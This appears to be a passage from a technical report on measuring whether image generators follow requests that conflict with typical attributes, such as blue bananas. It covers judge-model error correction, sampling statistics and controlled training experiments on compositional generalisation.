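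A judge's accuracy on ordinary pictures is a poor guide to its accuracy on edited ones. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the edited ones right, compared with 64.6% for the open model Gemma-4-31B. The models also gave the usual count more often when parts had been removed (64% to 67% of pictures) than when parts had been added (22% to 36%). In the design above, such a judge would probably misjudge a spider with six legs more often than an ant with eight, so balancing the grid for the generator may not balance the judge's errors.

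When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced specific names in the question, such as "parrot", with general ones, such as "animal", the results hardly changed, so the models were not getting the usual count from the name. Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy on edited pictures by only 4.3 points, and warning the models that some images were digitally altered had an effect of the same size.

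Counting might be an unusually hard case. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) built PriVE-Bench to cover more kinds of attribute, using 722 original pictures and 1,469 altered ones. The table shows the average results for eight vision-language models from 2025.

| What the alteration changes | Originals: correct | Altered: correct | Altered: usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
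| Presence of an expected part | 84.2% | 52.8% | 43.3% |
| Count | 83.1% | 17.0% | 77.9% |
| Logos and monograms on fashion items | 66.1% | 29.5% | 68.4% |
| Features of common objects | 85.7% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Contrast of a tumour in a brain scan | 53.4% | 34.6% | 59.2% |

These figures probably overstate a judge's errors in normal use, because Sun and colleagues deliberately stated what is usual before asking each question. A tester who opens with "bananas are usually yellow" would unintentionally make such errors more likely. Counting was the hardest case, but the models also did badly on the other attributes.

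The results also show that the tester has to check a judge separately for each attribute. GPT-5 was right on 85.1% of the altered common objects but only 15.1% of the altered counts, and Gemma-3-27B was right on only 21.6% of the common objects. Adding a close-up of the relevant part of the picture raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 points, but the average effect across all eight models was close to zero. Newer models may do better, but a tester can't assume so without trying them on conflict pictures.

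### Checking the judge against people

To check a judge, the tester draws one random sample of aligned pictures and another of conflict pictures, each spread over all the prompts. People label both samples without seeing the prompt, the name of the generator or the judge's answer. The judge answers the same questions, and the tester compares its answers with the people's labels.

The question about the attribute should be multiple choice and ask about nothing else, for example "What colour is the skin of this fruit?" The options should include the requested colour, the typical colour, several others and "cannot tell". "Is this a blue banana?" is worse because it reveals the request and asks about colour and class at once. Vision-language models also tend to agree, which is why Alzahrani and colleagues left out yes/no questions.

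The class needs a separate question, such as "What fruit is this?", preferably put to different people, so that a bowl of blueberries isn't counted as a blue banana. The judge's answers to this question also need checking on conflict pictures, because a judge used to yellow bananas may not recognise a blue one.

The aligned and conflict samples have to stay separate. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 99% of aligned pictures and 60% of conflict pictures. In a validation set of 900 aligned and 100 conflict pictures, overall agreement would be about 95%, even though the judge disagrees with people on 40% of the conflict pictures.

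The tester also shouldn't use the judge's verdicts to choose which pictures to check. A sample made up mostly of pictures the judge passed would leave out many correct pictures it missed, so the judge would seem to recognise more correct pictures than it does. If the generator hardly ever succeeds, there will be few correct conflict pictures to check. Recoloured photographs can make up the shortfall, but they give only a rough figure because they may be easier or harder for the judge than generated pictures.

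### Correcting the score for judge error

The check gives two error rates for conflict pictures. Let *r* be the share of correct pictures that the judge recognises as correct, and *f* the share of incorrect pictures that it wrongly passes. If the true conflict accuracy is *θ*, the judge will pass a share *p* of the pictures, where

$$p = r\theta + f(1-\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p-f}{r-f}$$

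Epidemiologists have long used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade text. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the form used here.

Suppose the judge recognises 80% of the true conflict pictures, wrongly passes 5% of the others and reports a conflict accuracy of 62%. The corrected figure is

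$$\theta = \frac{0.62 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} = 0.76$$

In a set of 1,000 pictures, 760 would be correct, and the judge would pass 608 of them. It would also pass 12 of the 240 incorrect ones, for a total of 620, which matches the number it reported.

The reversion rate needs the same correction, using the judge's error rates for the typical colour. If the judge labels 30% of the pictures as showing the typical colour, including 98% of those that do and 15% of those that don't, the corrected reversion rate is (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.98 − 0.15), or about 18%.

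The error rates are estimated from a limited number of labelled pictures, which adds uncertainty to the corrected score. Suppose people labelled 100 correct and 100 incorrect conflict pictures to estimate the two rates. If all the pictures are treated as independent, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 86% for the true conflict accuracy. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 80% figure. Under their rule for dividing up the labels, about three-quarters should go to correct pictures.

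In this example the tester would do better without the judge. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen conflict pictures and found 76% of them correct, the margin of error would be about 6 points, compared with 9 for the corrected score. Lee and colleagues derived a formula for when an automatic judge helps. It implies that a judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect pictures must be right at least 85% of the time before its corrected score can be more precise than a score from using the same number of human labels directly on the test pictures. Even then, the judge helps only if the true score is not too close to 0% or 100%.

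The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the test pictures as on the labelled ones. This would not hold if the tester measured those rates on aligned pictures and applied them to conflict pictures. If the judge recognised 98% of correct aligned pictures but 80% of correct conflict pictures, using the 98% figure would lower the corrected conflict accuracy from 76% to 61%.

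Borrowing error rates from another generator is just as risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models on biology questions. The better one led by 4.8 points, but the judge was much worse at grading its answers. The raw verdicts put it 11.5 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 21.8 points behind. Two generators that draw blue bananas in different styles could easily cause the same problem.

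Fiedler got better results with PPI++, which averages human labels of a model's own answers and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine that average, giving the judge less weight the less reliable it is. PPI++ got the direction of the biology comparison right but overestimated the difference. It needs new human labels for every model.

A reported conflict accuracy of 0% can mean that no picture is right, or that the judge missed every picture that is. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for AI agents that handle transactions, points out that a reported rate of zero can't be corrected without independent human data. Human labels can show how often the judge recognises correct conflict pictures. If it recognises 80% of them and passes none of 1,000 independent pictures, the true rate is probably below 0.4%.

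### Conflict accuracy, reversion rate and the gap

The tester should report conflict accuracy, the reversion rate, and the aligned-conflict gap, which is aligned accuracy minus conflict accuracy. The tester calculates all three after any correction for judge error.

Conflict accuracy and the reversion rate don't have to add up to 100%, because a picture can also fail in other ways. Two generators might both have a conflict accuracy of 40%, one with a reversion rate of 58% and the other with 5%. The first probably follows the class prior, while the second has some other problem.

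The gap is useful because it cancels out a generator's general weaknesses. A generator that draws one banana in five badly, regardless of colour, will score 80% on both aligned and conflict requests, so its gap is zero. However, the gap doesn't equal the share of requests that the generator ignores, because the class prior sometimes happens to supply the requested value, and an ignored request then still produces the right picture.

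### Estimating how often the generator follows the request

A simple model gives an estimate of that share. Suppose that for a fraction *s* of pictures the generator follows the requested colour perfectly, and for the rest it ignores the colour and draws from the class prior. With a prior of 90% yellow and 10% blue, the two accuracies are

$$A = s + 0.9(1-s), \qquad C = s + 0.1(1-s)$$

Here *A* is aligned accuracy and *C* is conflict accuracy. Subtracting one from the other gives a gap of 0.8(1 − *s*), so

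$$s = 1 - \frac{A-C}{0.8}$$

If aligned accuracy is 97% and conflict accuracy is 73%, the gap is 24 points and *s* is 1 − 0.24/0.8, or 70%. The generator therefore ignores the requested colour in 30% of cases, which is higher than the 24-point gap. For any other prior, the divisor is the frequency of the typical value minus that of the requested value, both measured with neutral requests. If the 10% of bananas with untypical colours were split evenly among nine colours, the divisor would be about 0.89 and *s* would rise to 73%.

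The tester can check the model by calculating *s* from each accuracy separately. Here both results are 70%, from (0.97 − 0.9)/0.1 for aligned accuracy and (0.73 − 0.1)/0.9 for conflict accuracy. If the accuracies were instead 90% and 60%, aligned accuracy would give *s* = 0% and conflict accuracy would give *s* = 56%, so the assumption of perfect execution must be wrong. The formula based on the gap still works if the generator spoils some of the pictures in which it follows the request, as long as it spoils the same share for aligned and conflict requests. It gives *s* = 62.5%, and both accuracies then fit if 90% of those pictures come out right.

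The estimate is misleading when conflict requests are harder to carry out for some reason other than the prior. A generator might respond to the word "blue" every time and still fail to draw a convincing blue banana because its training data contained none. The model would count those failures as ignored requests. It also assumes that each picture either follows the request or ignores it, so it doesn't suit a generator that blends the two colors and draws a greenish banana.

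The estimate also assumes that a generator that ignores the requested colour draws the same mixture of images as it does for a neutral request. This is false if its failures are mostly brown bananas or blueberries. The estimate is unstable when the typical value is only slightly more common than the requested one, because the divisor is then close to zero. An average *s* of 70% might mean that the generator follows the request 70% of the time for every class, or that it always follows the request for seven classes out of ten and never for the other three.

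A judge that shares the prior distorts this estimate too. The imaginary perfect generator in the CounterCount example scored 91.6% and 49.5%, a gap of 42.1 points. With a 90/10 prior, the formula would put the share of requests it follows at only 47%, although it follows all of them.

### How many independent pictures the test has

Pictures from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so a thousand pictures from a few prompts provide less evidence than a thousand independent ones would. If a generator can't draw a green stop sign, most of 50 attempts with different seeds will fail, and the later ones add little information beyond the first few.

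The within-prompt correlation, *ρ*, measures this tendency. It is 0 if the pictures from one prompt are no more alike in success than pictures from different prompts, and 1 if each prompt either always succeeds or always fails. With *m* pictures for each prompt and *N* pictures in all, the number of independent pictures that would give the same precision is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

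For 20 prompts with 50 pictures each and a correlation of 0.3 between pictures from the same prompt, the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.3) = 1,000 / 15.7, or about 64. If conflict accuracy is 73%, the margin of error is about 11 points, rather than the roughly 3 points obtained by treating all 1,000 pictures as independent.

More pictures per prompt would hardly help. Even an unlimited number from 20 prompts would give a score only as precise as one from 20/0.3, or about 67, independent pictures. Using 100 prompts with 10 pictures each keeps the total at 1,000 but is equivalent to about 270 independent pictures. At the same correlation, the 540 pictures in the design above, 30 for each of 18 conflict requests, are equivalent to about 56. A tester who wants precise figures should therefore add classes rather than seeds.

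The correlation is seldom known in advance, but instead of estimating it, the tester can use a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation many times on resampled data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a suitable version for a study in which a language model judged reviews of 82 scientific papers. In each of 10,000 rounds, the program drew 82 papers at random, allowing repeats, and kept all the comparisons for each one. It also drew new values for the judge's error rates, because these had been estimated from a limited number of human labels, and then applied the correction. The middle 95% of the results formed the confidence interval.

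In a conflict test, the unit to resample is the prompt rather than the paper. If several prompts concern the same class, such as blue and green bananas, it is safer to resample whole classes, because those prompts may fail for the same reason. For the aligned-conflict gap, each resampled class should include both its aligned and conflict pictures.

### Why aggregate statistics can't replace the test

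Some generators have separate internal codes for the class and for everything else, but checking those codes may not be an adequate substitute for judging pictures one by one. Bach and colleagues studied a model that compresses a picture of a digit into a content code, meant to represent the digit, and a style code, meant to represent features like slant and thickness. To generate a 4, a program picks a content code typical of 4s and a random style code from a bell-shaped distribution that is the same for every digit. This works as intended only if the style code contains no information about the digit.

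Researchers often check whether the style code is independent of the digit by comparing the style codes of all the pictures together with the bell-shaped distribution. Bach and colleagues proved that even a perfect match can't establish independence. For example, if a bell curve is divided into ten slices of equal area and each digit's codes fill one slice, the codes together match the curve exactly, but anyone who knows which slice a code is in also knows the digit.

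The trained model had this problem. Its style codes matched the target distribution closely, and grouping pictures by their content codes put 99.15% of them with the right digit. But when asked for a particular digit, the model drew it only 16% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A simple classifier could identify the digit from the style code every time.

The researchers found the cause by giving the model conflicting codes. They combined the content code of one digit with the style code of another, and 96.5% of the resulting pictures showed the digit that had supplied the style. Rebuilding ordinary pictures doesn't reveal the fault because both codes then come from the same picture and agree.

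Drawing the style code from the distribution for the requested digit raised accuracy from 16% to 97%. The improvement comes largely from supplying the digit through the style code, so it doesn't show that the content code has gained control. The same method reached only 41% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

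## Tests on generators trained on known data

When a released generator draws a yellow banana for "a blue banana", the tester usually can't find out how many blue bananas were in its training data. The text encoder may also have garbled the word "blue" before the rest of the generator received it. Researchers can avoid both problems by training a small generator themselves. They decide how often each attribute value occurs with each class, and give the request as labels or numbers instead of a sentence. They can then change the correlation, retrain the generator and measure how the conflict score changes. They can also train the judge on pictures of every class-attribute pair, so that it doesn't share the generator's prior.

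### Drawing combinations that never occurred in training

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. They had noticed that Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw lizards and goldfish in unusual colours, but when asked for a panda in an unusual colour, it changed the background or lighting instead. They suspected the model had never seen pandas in different colours.

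In one controlled test, researchers trained a diffusion model on 5,000 pictures of simple shapes. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which makes eight combinations. The training set contained only a starting combination and the three that differ from it in one attribute. Three of the four absent combinations were one change away from the nearest training combination, and the fourth was two changes away.

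The generator first learned the combinations in its training data, then those one change away, and finally the one that was two changes away. A diffusion model can therefore correctly draw some combinations it was not trained on, at least when the pictures are this simple.

The score for each picture was the product of three probabilities, one for each attribute. If all three rise steadily from 0.5 (chance) to 0.9, the product rises from 0.125 to 0.73. Most of that rise comes late, so the ability to combine attributes can seem to appear suddenly. The same is true of conflict accuracy, because a picture must show both the right class and the right attribute. Researchers who stop training too early may therefore conclude that a generator ignores requests when it is still learning to follow them.

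One weakness of this experiment is that Okawa and colleagues trained their judge on the same data as the generator, with the same combinations missing. The later studies of coloured digits and faces used judges trained on all combinations.

### Rare and absent colours of digits

The cleanest comparison of rare and absent pairs comes from Gaudi and colleagues, who trained generators on handwritten digits in coloured ink. The class is the digit and the attribute is the colour, with ten of each, making 100 pairs. They made three versions of the training data. In the uniform version, all pairs were equally common. In the uneven version, two favoured colours each made up about 25% of a digit's pictures, and the other eight made up about 6% each. In the third version, each digit appeared only in its favoured colours, and the digit 9 had just one, so 19 pairs were present and 81 were absent.

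They also compared two ways of making a request. In joint sampling, the network receives both labels at once, such as "4" and "green". In marginal sampling, it makes one noise estimate from the digit alone, another from the colour alone and a third from no label. The sampling program combines them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z,d) + \epsilon(z,k) - \epsilon(z)$$

Here *z* is the noisy picture, *d* the digit and *k* the colour. The program starts with the estimate for a 4 and adds the change that "green" makes by itself. One network can produce all these estimates because Gaudi and colleagues blanked each label in a random 20% of training examples.

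The formula is valid only if digit and colour are independent once the picture is known:

$$p(d,k \mid x) = p(d \mid x)\,p(k \mid x)$$

This assumption is reasonable for coloured digits, because anyone looking at a clear picture *x* can read the digit, and knowing the colour label wouldn't change their answer.

Gaudi and colleagues measured how far each network departed from this rule. They added noise to a real picture and compared the network's errors in estimating that noise under different labels. A smaller error means the label has a higher probability under the network. From these errors they calculated probabilities for each digit, each colour and each digit-colour pair. They then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the probabilities for pairs with the products of the separate digit and colour probabilities. The divergence is zero when the two match.

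| Training data | Joint sampling | Marginal sampling | Departure from independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally common | 99.98% | 98.15% | 0.16 |
| All pairs present, unevenly | 99.98% | 86.10% | 0.30 |
| 81 of 100 pairs absent | 33.14% | 7.40% | 2.75 |

The percentages give the share of pictures with the right digit in the right colour. The last row counts only the absent pairs. The standard Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed 1, so the figures in the last column must be on another scale and are useful only for comparing the rows.

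With joint sampling, uneven training data did not measurably lower the score. A class-prior generator would draw the requested colour about 6% of the time for the rarer pairs, but this one was almost always right. For pairs absent from the training data, the score fell to 33.14%. A class-prior generator would score 0% on these pairs because the requested colour never occurred with that digit, so this generator was producing some new combinations. Gaudi and colleagues don't report a reversion rate, so it is unclear how many of the failures showed the right digit in one of its usual colours.

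The difference arises because training pictures directly correct the network's estimate of what a pair looks like, even if the pair is rare. If a pair is absent from the training data, the network has to estimate its appearance from other pairs.

Marginal sampling did worse because a request for "4" alone is a neutral request. In the uneven data, half the 4s had one of two colours, so the estimate for "4" favoured those colours. The estimate for "green" likewise favoured the digits that were often green. In the fruit example, the estimate for "banana" favours yellow and the estimate for "blue" favours blueberries, and both make a blue banana harder to generate.

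Training a separate network for each attribute doesn't solve this, because each network still learns from correlated data. Gaudi and colleagues tried it and got 96.40%, 82.61% and 10.85% on the three versions of the data.

The pictures generated from neutral requests were more lopsided in colour than the training data. Entropy, a measure of variety, would be 3.32 bits if all ten colours were equally common. The uneven training data have an entropy of 3.0 bits for most digits, equivalent to eight equally common colours. The standard generator's pictures of 4s had an entropy of 1.71 bits, equivalent to about three. Nam and colleagues saw the same exaggeration in their celebrity-face generator.

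### How rare is rare?

The 99.98% score for uneven data should be treated with caution because the "rare" pairs were not very rare. The original digit collection has about 6,000 training pictures of each digit, so a pair with a 6% share would have several hundred examples. The favoured colours were only four times as common as the others, and none came close to the 80% share that Rassin and colleagues required for a default.

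Blue bananas may make up one in several thousand banana pictures in a web collection. Gaudi and colleagues tested no shares between 6% and zero, so their results don't show where accuracy starts to fall or whether it falls gradually. Okawa and colleagues found that generators needed considerably more training steps to combine less frequent attribute values. A generator might therefore fail on a very rare pair because training ended before it had learned to combine them.

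Absent pairs aren't always hard either. Gaudi and colleagues ran another test with pictures of solid objects in a room, which vary in six attributes such as shape, size and wall colour. With joint sampling, a standard generator got 95.88% of the absent combinations right. The 33.14% for digits therefore applies to one pattern of missing pairs and isn't a general limit.

### Penalising dependence between attributes

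Gaudi and colleagues designed CoInD to make the network's estimates obey the independence rule. They added a penalty to the usual training error:

$$L = \|\epsilon - \epsilon(z,d,k)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\epsilon(z,d) + \epsilon(z,k) - \epsilon(z,d,k) - \epsilon(z)\|^2$$

The first term is the ordinary error in estimating the noise *ε*. The second is a penalty, weighted by *λ*, that is zero when the estimate for both labels together equals the combination used in marginal sampling.

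A toy example from the same study shows why this helps with absent pairs. Suppose each picture consists of two numbers, and the training pictures cluster around (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The request is for the missing cluster at (1, 1). A standard model has seen a first number of 1 only at (1, −1) and a second number of 1 only at (−1, 1), so marginal sampling produces points between those two clusters. The penalty makes the model treat the two changes as additive, which puts the missing cluster in the right place:

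$$(1,-1) + (-1,1) - (-1,-1) = (1,1)$$

By the same logic, a generator could produce a blue banana by applying the difference between a yellow shirt and a blue shirt to a yellow banana.

On absent digit pairs, the penalty raised accuracy from 33.14% to 68.82% with joint sampling and from 7.40% to 52.38% with marginal sampling. On the uneven data, it raised accuracy with marginal sampling from 86.10% to 99.95%. Within the 52.38% average, some absent pairs came out right more than 90% of the time and others almost never, and certain colours failed with many digits.

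If the penalty is too strong, the generator effectively ignores the request, as Gaudi and colleagues observed at high values of *λ*. The penalty is zero when the network gives the same estimate whatever the labels, because the four estimates in the second term cancel. A good independence score is therefore evidence of control only if the pictures also match the requests.

### Smiling men and blonde women

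The same method gave very different results on photographs of celebrities. Gaudi and colleagues trained a generator on every combination of sex and smiling except smiling men, then asked it for smiling men. In another experiment, *Compositional World Knowledge Leads to High Utility Synthetic Data* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) left out blonde women, then asked for them.

| Combination missing from training | Standard training | With the penalty |
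|---|---|---|
| Smiling men, joint sampling | 2.51% | 8.63% |
| Smiling men, marginal sampling | 10.55% | 8.79% |
| Blonde women | 41.33% | 85.43% |

For smiling men, the penalty more than tripled a very low score with joint sampling and slightly reduced the score with marginal sampling. Separate networks for sex and smiling scored higher than either, at 24.20%, though their pictures were less realistic by FID than those of the penalised generator. The smile classifier used for scoring was wrong on about 8% of real photographs, so a score of 8.63% could consist largely of unsmiling men misclassified as smiling. Correcting the score would require the classifier's error rate on men.

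The result for blonde women is much stronger. A generator trained on all the combinations scored 96.58%, so the penalty closed most of the gap. The researchers also trained a hair-colour classifier entirely on generated pictures and tested it on real ones. Its accuracy on its worst group was 80.7% with pictures from the penalised generator and 55.8% with pictures from the standard one. This supports the judge's scores, because poor pictures of blonde women would have trained the classifier badly. But the penalty lowered overall accuracy from 90.0% to 84.1%.

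It isn't clear why the two experiments differ so much. Gaudi and colleagues suggest that a smile is harder to control because it is a small detail, while hair covers a large area. But the pictures of smiling men were also larger, at 128 by 128 pixels instead of 64 by 64. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that changed only the attribute.

In both experiments, the generators also added unrequested attributes that were correlated with the requested one. The standard generator's training images showed smiles only on women, and when the researchers strengthened the smile in its pictures of men, it added long hair and earrings. The generator trained without blonde women gave some blonde women beards. Nam and colleagues found a similar effect with ordinary correlations: a request for blond hair also affected the person's sex and eyewear. A tester who checks only the requested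 attribute would miss these changes.

### Scoring with rules and a simple baseline

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, built a test bed called the Visual Generative Lab, which trains generators on drawings of plain shapes. Photographs need a trained judge, but these drawings are simple enough for a program to score by measurement. To check size, the program separates the shape from the background, counts its pixels and calculates the radius, accepting an error of about 5%. Position must be within 2 pixels and rotation within 5 degrees, and the number of objects must be exact. For colour, the program picks the closest of the eight training colours.

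Sethi and colleagues checked the rules on correct drawings, and every rule scored 100% in the main experiments. However, correct drawings can't show how the rules handle malformed shapes.

They also tested single attributes at values missing from training. For size and rotation outside the training range, they compared the generator with a hypothetical one that always draws the nearest training value. If training included radii from 5 to 20 pixels, this baseline would draw a circle of radius 20 when asked for 25. It serves the same purpose as the class-prior generator in a conflict test. They also calculated its score for the other cases.

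| Attribute | Gaps in the range: generator | Gaps in the range: baseline | Outside the range: generator | Outside the range: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 96.8% | about 70% | 51.5% | 7.1% |
| Position | 97.4% | 100% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Rotation | 100% | 100% | 68.0% | 11.2% |
| Number of objects | not tested | not tested | 52.5% | 0% |

The training positions were so close together that the baseline, which draws the nearest one, always passes, so the generator's 97.4% for unseen positions is not strong evidence of control. Only the size result shows that the generator could fill in a gap in the training values. Outside the training range, it beat the baseline on every attribute, although its accuracy was far from reliable.

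Results outside the training range also varied widely between training runs. Ten generators trained on the same rotation data, differing only in their random seed, scored between 32.3% and 100%. Four made almost no errors, while three failed badly near the angle furthest from the training range. A conflict score from one trained generator may therefore depend as much on the seed as on the data. Gaudi and colleagues give a single figure for each setting, so the spread of their results is unknown.

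### Accuracy rises with the number of combinations seen

Sethi and colleagues provide more direct evidence on absent pairs by testing two attributes at once. They trained generators on about 25%, 50% or 75% of the possible combinations and tested them on the rest. Every attribute value appeared in training at least once, so only the combinations were new. The table shows the accuracy for one attribute from each of seven pairs, averaged over six training runs.

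| Attributes requested together | Attribute scored | 25% seen | 50% seen | 75% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Shape | 93.2% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Colour and number | Number | 38.2% | 37.7% | 97.4% |
| Position and size | Size | 46.3% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9% | 54.6% | 100% |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 5.6% | 73.8% | 100% |
| Size and shape | Size | 26.2% | 50.5% | 72.3% |
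| Shape and number | Shape | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |

In the row for position and shape, the generator seems to rely on a prior. With 25% of combinations in training, each position appeared with only one or two of the four shapes. On new combinations, the generator put the object in the right place 97.6% of the time but drew the right shape only 12.9% of the time. Random guessing among the four shapes would score 25%, and always drawing a shape seen at that position in training would score 0%, so the result is about halfway between the two. Sethi and colleagues don't report which shapes the generator drew instead, so some of the failures may be malformed objects.

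In these tests, generators trained on more combinations were also trained on more pictures and for longer. To separate these effects, Sethi and colleagues ran another experiment on colour and shape with the total number of pictures fixed. Accuracy still rose with the number of combinations, even though there were fewer pictures of each. Adding pictures of the same combinations did not consistently improve accuracy.

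Accuracy on new combinations seemed to depend on how many colours each shape appeared in. With about 15,000 training pictures, it was around 40% when each shape had two colours on average, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more. The digits in Gaudi and colleagues' third data set also had about two colours each, and their generator scored 33.14%. The experiments differ in many ways, but the similar figures suggest that the generator failed because each digit appeared in too few colours.

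If this holds more widely, a generator that had seen bananas in several other colours could learn to draw blue ones without seeing any. A class that is always the same colour would be the hardest case, and conflict tests usually target such classes.

### When a low score has another cause

Shape and number was the only pair where neither attribute improved as training covered more combinations. Even with 75% of combinations in training, the generator got the shape right in 10.0% of pictures and the number right in 46.4%. In 79% of its pictures, neighbouring objects merged into one blob, which fails the shape rule. The objects in the training pictures were only a few pixels apart, so a small drawing error was enough to join them. A person might accept two touching squares as two squares, so the low accuracy is weak evidence that the generator ignored the request.

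The generator can't learn size independently of shape, because the same size number produces different areas for a circle, a square and a triangle. Two-thirds of the size errors were triangles of one particular size that came out about 8% too large. A tester would face the same difficulty with "a large mouse", because "large" means a different size for a mouse than for an elephant.

An unfamiliar attribute value can also make a generator get the class wrong. Sethi and colleagues trained one generator on size, position, shape and colour, and it was always right on new combinations of familiar values. When they asked for a position outside the training range, shape accuracy fell to 32.0%, although the requested shapes were familiar, while colour accuracy stayed at 100%. In a conflict test, such a failure would look like a loss of the class, even though the unusual attribute value had caused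 it.

One real generator behaved much like the nearest-value baseline. Sethi and colleagues trained it on position and rotation, using only four angles between 45 and 315 degrees. When they asked for angles outside that range, it scored 0% and drew nearly every arrow at the nearest training angle.

### Training objectives and missing labels

All the generators so far are diffusion models. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, compared diffusion models with MaskGIT, which divides a picture into patches and represents each patch by a code from a fixed list. MaskGIT learns to fill in missing codes, much as a language model predicts words. Like Okawa and colleagues, they used simple shapes with three attributes. They tested combinations one or two attribute changes away from those in the training data.

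The diffusion model learned to draw the combinations absent from the training data, while MaskGIT did much worse. To find out why, Farid and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time. Replacing MaskGIT's choice among fixed codes with a prediction of continuous numbers produced a large improvement, and then switching to a diffusion objective added comparatively little. Filling in missing patches was not the problem, because another model did this successfully while predicting continuous numbers. The researchers can only speculate about the mechanism, but their result means that a conflict score for one type of generator may not apply to another trained on the same data.

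They saw a similar difference in driving videos. They left certain combinations of time of day and turning direction out of the training data and measured how often the generated videos resembled the missing combination. Both models had modest success, but the diffusion version did considerably better. The MaskGIT version tended to produce combinations it had seen, as a generator following the prior would.

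The training labels also affected the results. When Farid and colleagues randomly removed 10% of the attribute labels during training, the diffusion model became inconsistent and failed on several combinations absent from the training data, even though the test requests were complete. Replacing exact values with broad categories, such as "red" instead of a precise hue, also made the results less stable, and combining the two changes gave the worst results. Web captions similarly leave out most attributes and describe the rest loosely.

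This finding points to a possible problem for CoInD, which has to blank individual labels during training to obtain its separate estimates. The penalty may compensate for the harm, but neither study tests that. Sethi and colleagues found a related problem when they blanked the size label in 10% of training examples so that they could use guidance. At every guidance scale, that generator was less accurate outside the training range than one trained with all its labels, although they trained only one generator with blanked labels.

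### What carries over to large models

A network trained to reproduce its data will learn that bananas are usually yellow, and an estimate made from "banana" alone will contain that preference. This should also apply to large generators because it follows from the training objective, and a larger network would learn the preference more accurately. The objective doesn't determine how much of this preference remains when the prompt also says "blue".

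The exact figures don't apply to generators trained on web-scale data. Six colours per shape may be enough for plain drawings, but no one knows the equivalent number for photographs of fruit. Okawa and colleagues compare their small models to laboratory mice, which can suggest how a brain works but can't settle how to treat a human patient. Farid and colleagues point out that in web-scale data the relevant attributes are unknown or entangled. Researchers must decide what the attributes are before they can count combinations, and showing that a pair is absent is harder still.

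CoInD faces the same obstacle, since it needs a list of attributes and a label for each one, and adding new values means retraining. Gaudi and colleagues applied it to a large model by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the celebrity photographs, again without smiling men. With joint sampling, the score for smiling men was 56.57% after ordinary fine-tuning and 58.57% with the penalty. With marginal sampling, the penalty raised it from 14.19% to 49.15%. But Stable Diffusion's original training data almost certainly included smiling men, which probably explains why the joint score was so much higher than the 2.51% for the generator trained from scratch. A released model may also have abilities that a particular request does not elicit.

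Sethi and colleagues also replaced the numbers in their requests with sentences that CLIP, a standard text encoder, had turned into lists of numbers. The generators for size and rotation still drew their training values perfectly, but accuracy fell from 96.8% to 13.3% for sizes between the training values, and from 100% to 60.9% for angles between them. Each attribute had only one training run, but the results suggest that a generator can have trouble with an unfamiliar request simply because the encoder doesn't preserve the order of the values.

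Sethi and colleagues also gave eight released text-to-image models some of the same tasks, such as drawing a red circle of a given width on a white background. The best model, FLUX.2 klein, placed the circle correctly in 89.4% of pictures and drew the right number of circles in 58.0%. None did better than chance on size. PixArt-α passed 31.7% of the time, but the size of its circles hardly changed with the size requested. Across the models, asking for a circle 100 pixels wider made it only about 1 to 8 pixels wider on average. A circle has no typical size, so a class prior can't easily explain this failure. A researcher who ran a conflict test by asking these models for a giant mouse would need a control like this one before attributing a failure to what the models had learned about mice.

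## Tests on released text-to-image models

Companies rarely publish the training data of the image generators they release, so testers have to estimate the class prior from the images that neutral requests produce. Commercial services may also hide the seed, the exact model version and any changes they make to the prompt.

Text-to-image models take requests as sentences, so testers are not limited to attribute values that the model's designers listed as labels. They can ask for iced coke in a tea cup, or for a world where gravity pulls sideways. But a generator may fail on such a request for reasons unrelated to what is typical, such as the sentence's length or a rule whose consequences are hard to work out. A fair test needs to compare the unusual request with an ordinary one that is just as long and complicated, and published tests often lack this comparison.

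### Iced coke in a tea cup

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, studied cases where image generators replace something in the prompt with something it never mentions. When they asked for "a tea cup of iced coke" in 2023, leading generators drew the coke in a glass. In this report's terms, the coke is the class, its container is the attribute, and a glass is the typical value.

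They started with 50 pairs found by hand and had GPT-3.5, a language model, suggest more, which gave 499 usable pairs. GPT-3.5 then wrote five prompts for each pair, the generators made four pictures per prompt, and people checked all 20 pictures. For 272 pairs, none of the 20 was right. The researchers attributed 173 of these failures to an unmentioned third concept, like the glass. The collection is called LC-Mis, for "latent concept misalignment".

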